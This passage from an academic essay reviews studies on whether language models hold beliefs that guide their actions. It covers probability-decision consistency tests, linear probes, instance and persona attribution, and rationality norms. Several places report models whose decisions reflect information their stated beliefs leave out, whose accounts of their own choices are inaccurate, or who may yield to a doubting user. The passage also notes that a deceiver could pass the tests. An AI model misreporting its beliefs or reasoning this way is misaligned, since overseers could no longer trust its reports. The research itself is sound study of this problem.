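They tested six small models on 200 cases with varying costs and wording, collecting 16,000 decisions for each way of prompting. When the models gave only a probability and a decision, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same response. Mentioning costs in the prompt also shifted the probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain. This is a separate failure, because the student's chance of dropping out doesn't depend on what support costs. With step-by-step reasoning, three of the six models contradicted themselves in only 5 to 8 per cent of decisions.

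The researchers then trained the models to keep the belief they had already reported and to choose the action that followed from it. The training did not reveal whether the student had dropped out. After training with step-by-step reasoning, the same three models contradicted themselves in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions with familiar wording. On kinds of payoff that were missing from the training, three of the six did worse than they had before training when simply asked to reason. They seem to have learned, in part, how to handle familiar problems rather than a general way of acting on a belief.

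Another test replaced one or both costs in the prompt with an irrelevant sentence, so that no decision was justified. When asked for a short answer, the untrained models correctly identified which cost was missing, if any, in only 11 to 43 per cent of cases. Training raised this to at least 85 per cent.

### Leaving the costs open

Telling a model the costs doesn't guarantee that it cares about them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, therefore devised tests that make no assumption about how much the model minds each kind of mistake. Their main condition is that, given the model's belief, its action should not depend further on the true state. If *a* is the action, *θ* the true state and *b* the belief, this is

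*a* ⊥ *θ* | *b*,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given".

Suppose the model reports a 0.3 probability of illness for each of 200 patients, 60 of whom are ill, and treats 100 of the 200. If 0.3 sums up everything it has gathered about who is ill, about 30 of the treated patients should be ill, because it has no further information to choose by. If 45 of them are ill, its decisions reflect information that its reports left out. Such models must, in the researchers' phrase, "know more than they say". No preferences about treatment and illness would explain the pattern if 0.3 were the model's real belief.

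This conclusion assumes limits on what the preferences can depend on. Suppose the model likes treating people over sixty, who are more often ill. Its decisions would then track illness without any hidden belief about illness. Yamin, Tang and colleagues accept that nobody could distinguish this preference from a hidden belief by observing the model. They rule it out by letting preferences depend only on the action and the true state, and they count any other information about illness in the decisions as part of the belief. This restriction is a choice about how to interpret the model, not a finding from the data, and it is needed because preferences that could depend on anything would explain every possible decision.

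The condition isn't enough, because a model that reported random numbers and treated patients at random would satisfy it. So the researchers also require beliefs to guide actions. As the reported probability of illness rises, the model must become more inclined towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. They prove that when both conditions hold, the model behaves exactly as some nearly rational agent with the reported beliefs would. "Nearly rational" means the agent mostly maximises expected utility but may choose with some randomness. Passing still doesn't prove that the model has those beliefs, since a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass too.

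The researchers tried this on GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, with four medical tasks concerning heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. Each model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the independence test. To see how much this mattered, the researchers predicted who was ill from the reported probability alone, and then from the probability and the model's decision together. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by about 5 or 6 per cent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by about 15 per cent for Llama. The models did better on the requirement that beliefs guide actions, which nine combinations clearly met, six may have met only weakly, and one violated.

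A model can act on a belief that is inconsistent with its other beliefs. Suppose half of the patients with certain notes smoke, and the model assigns a 0.4 probability of illness to the smokers and 0.2 to the non-smokers. If it isn't told whether one of these patients smokes, it should assign 0.3, the average of the two. The models often departed from this rule, and those whose decisions best matched their beliefs were not reliably the best at following it.

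### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, predicting the results of social science experiments, and the party game Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly killing the others. They asked each model sixteen questions about each case, three about how likely something was and thirteen asking for a decision, and didn't treat any single answer as the model's belief.

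They then assumed that all sixteen answers depended on one hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. Without further restrictions, a single number could encode any behaviour, so they required that a higher degree of belief always make the corresponding decision more likely. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Allowing for two hidden numbers did not improve the predictions. For the best models, predictions based on the answer to one question asking for a probability were over 90 per cent as successful as those based on all the answers together.

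Some of the questions described the same choice in different words. A model might be told to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least one third, told to treat a missed case as twice as bad as an unnecessary test, or offered a bet that gained two points if the patient was ill and lost one if not. Someone who cares only about the average result should start to screen or bet at a probability of one third in all three versions. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept the bet. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest model examined, GPT-5.6 Terra.

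### Why the results differ

The studies seem to disagree. Pal and colleagues found that strong models often bet against their own beliefs, while Smolin and Wilder found that strong models are coherent. This is partly because the studies apply different standards. Suppose a model treats every patient whose probability of disease it puts above 0.25, although the stated costs imply a threshold of 0.4. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues would count its decision to treat at 0.3 as an error. Yamin, Tang and colleagues would not, because someone who feared untreated disease more would decide the same way. Smolin and Wilder would find the model easy to predict and would add that it didn't follow the instructions about costs.

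The failures on all sixteen medical combinations are also compatible with fairly coherent models, because the test detects any extra information in decisions, however little, and the better models' decisions carried little on average. Smolin and Wilder also found only a small amount in capable models, using the degree of belief they had inferred instead of a single reported one.

The models and prompts also differed. Pal and colleagues tested older models, and Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested small ones. Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning before every answer, whereas the small models did worst when they answered immediately. So capable models that reason first probably act much as if they had degrees of belief, at least in short, self-contained decisions. Wilder worked on three of these four studies, so more evidence from other groups would be useful. Smolin and Wilder leave longer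 tasks to future research. The experiments with the search tool and the doubting user are closer to such tasks, and in them the fit between confidence and action was only moderate.

A model's choices can also be predictable even if its reports about them are not fully accurate. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options described by several attributes and name the attribute that had mattered most. The choices followed a structure that made them predictable, but the models' reports only partly matched that structure.

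### Looking inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can reveal what a model believes. Bets can help reveal a person's credences because the person wants the money, but a model can't receive money, and it is unclear whether it would care if it could. However, researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, which they can't do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the model for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that helps determine what the model writes.

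The usual tool is a probe, a separate program that tries to work out from a model's internal activity whether the model takes a sentence to be true. A probe may pick up something else, such as whether a sentence sounds like an encyclopaedia. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore set four criteria, which an internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the states that mark sentences as true should mostly go with true sentences, at least where we would expect the model to know.
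- Coherence: the marks should fit together, for example by obeying the rules of probability.
- Uniformity: the same kind of mark should work for different subjects, such as medicine and geography.
- Use: the model should rely on the marks in deciding what to write.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied these criteria using linear probes, which look for a direction in a model's internal activity that separates true sentences from false ones. The probes did this well in large models. Shifting the activity along a probe's direction reliably changed what the model did next, which is evidence that the model uses the information the probe found. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied material found directions that worked across subjects. The results were most encouraging for single attention heads, small components that move information between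 words.

This is better evidence than accuracy alone, because a probe might find information that doesn't affect the model's output. But as Yamin, Tang and colleagues point out, researchers usually train probes on sentences they have already labelled as true or false. Such a probe learns where the model's activity matches the researchers' opinions. If the model has a false belief, the probe may miss it, or the researchers may mistake it for an error in the probe.

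*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using artificial data. A simple process moves between hidden states and produces symbols, and the model receives only the symbols. The researchers know the process, so they can calculate the probability of each hidden state from the symbols so far. Linear probes recovered these probabilities from the model's internal activity. The researchers also checked whether the probes were merely recovering the model's predictions of the next symbol. For one process, the hidden-state probabilities and the next-symbol predictions are mathematically equivalent, and there, as expected, the probes found nothing beyond the predictions. However, these "belief states" concern an artificial process, and recovering them doesn't show that the model uses them.

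### Which entity has the belief

So far we have spoken of what "the model" believes, but Chalmers thinks we talk to something tied to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder, citing Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin's *Where is the mind?* (2026) among others, list three candidates for what holds the belief. The belief might belong to the model itself (the trained network), to an instance (the network together with the text of one conversation), or to something in between, such as the model while it plays a particular persona.

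To compare the first two, Smolin and Wilder had a model reason about the same case five times, then asked it for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. They did this for 30 cases in each area with two models. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. One instance's answers helped predict another's decisions, but an instance's own answers usually predicted its decisions better. So instances have much in common, presumably from training, but diverge as they reason.

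Differences between instances can affect the results of the other tests. Suppose one instance reads the patient's notes and reports 0.3, and another reasons differently, arrives at 0.45 and treats. Each is consistent with its own reasoning, but if we attribute both the report and the decision to the model, it seems to act against its stated belief. Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked for beliefs and decisions in separate conversations, so that one wouldn't influence the other. Some of the extra information they found in the decisions may therefore come from differences between instances. Such differences can't explain why the small models contradicted themselves within a single response.

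The same question arises when a model is asked the same thing again and contradicts itself. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that the leading models it tested rarely did this, but models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often did, even about AI safety and their own ability to introspect. On a view like Chalmers's, this needn't be incoherence. But people who ask what a model believes usually want to know what it will say next time, and if its instances disagree this much, there may be no useful answer.

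Personas make the question harder. Suppose the neighbour asks a chatbot to play a doctor in a novel who thinks every patient has scurvy. The chatbot reports a 0.9 probability of scurvy and prescribes oranges when playing the doctor, but reports 0.01 otherwise. Its decisions fit its reports in both cases. An interpretationist can attribute one belief to the doctor and another to the chatbot, if that gives the best predictions. Researchers could repeat the experiment with personas in place of pieces of reasoning to see which answers belong together, but this wouldn't show whether playing a character who believes something counts as believing it. We can settle this for a human actor by watching how she acts after the show. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is to check what stays the same when its persona changes.

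### Coherence and the three claims

In *do llms have beliefs*, Wilder applies Davidson's point to language models, arguing that without some normative standard, sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences would explain any behaviour. This supports one part of claim (1), that attributors must use a standard of rationality.

It doesn't show that they must endorse that standard. Yamin, Tang and colleagues note that their independence condition also holds for agents who treat risk as prospect theory says people do. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed that theory to describe how people's choices depart from expected utility, not to recommend such choices. A researcher who thinks such agents choose badly could still use the condition to test whether their reports match the beliefs they act on. Smolin and Wilder likewise predict weaker models' choices from the thresholds those models actually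 use, even where the instructions set different ones.

Two researchers could accept every number in these studies and expect the same decisions from a model, but still disagree about claim (2). One could think that a model that reports 0.3 and treats the patient has done something it ought not to do, and the other that it has only departed from a pattern that makes models easier to predict. Observing more decisions wouldn't settle their disagreement. The tests also don't show whether truth is the standard for a model's states, since a model could be coherent and wrong about nearly every patient. Hofweber and colleagues hold that whether it is depends partly on what the model was trained for, and two models with different training could give the same answers.

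Coherence is no better as a test of claim (3). A bee can fly where its map indicates without accepting any rule, and someone who accepts the rules of probability can still misapply them. A more relevant test would be how a model responds when someone points out a mismatch. If we told the model that 0.3 is below the threshold of 0.4, it might take back its decision, as a chess player takes back an illegal move. The experiment in which a user says that an answer is wrong comes closest to this, but the user gives no reason, so a model that changes its answer may only be going along with the user.

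A model that corrected itself for good reasons might do so because its developers had trained it to. That alone wouldn't rule out its accepting a norm, since on Sellars's account adults also train children to correct themselves. We would still have to decide whether reliably correcting one's mistakes is enough to count as accepting a norm, or whether, as Haugeland thought, one must also care about getting things right.
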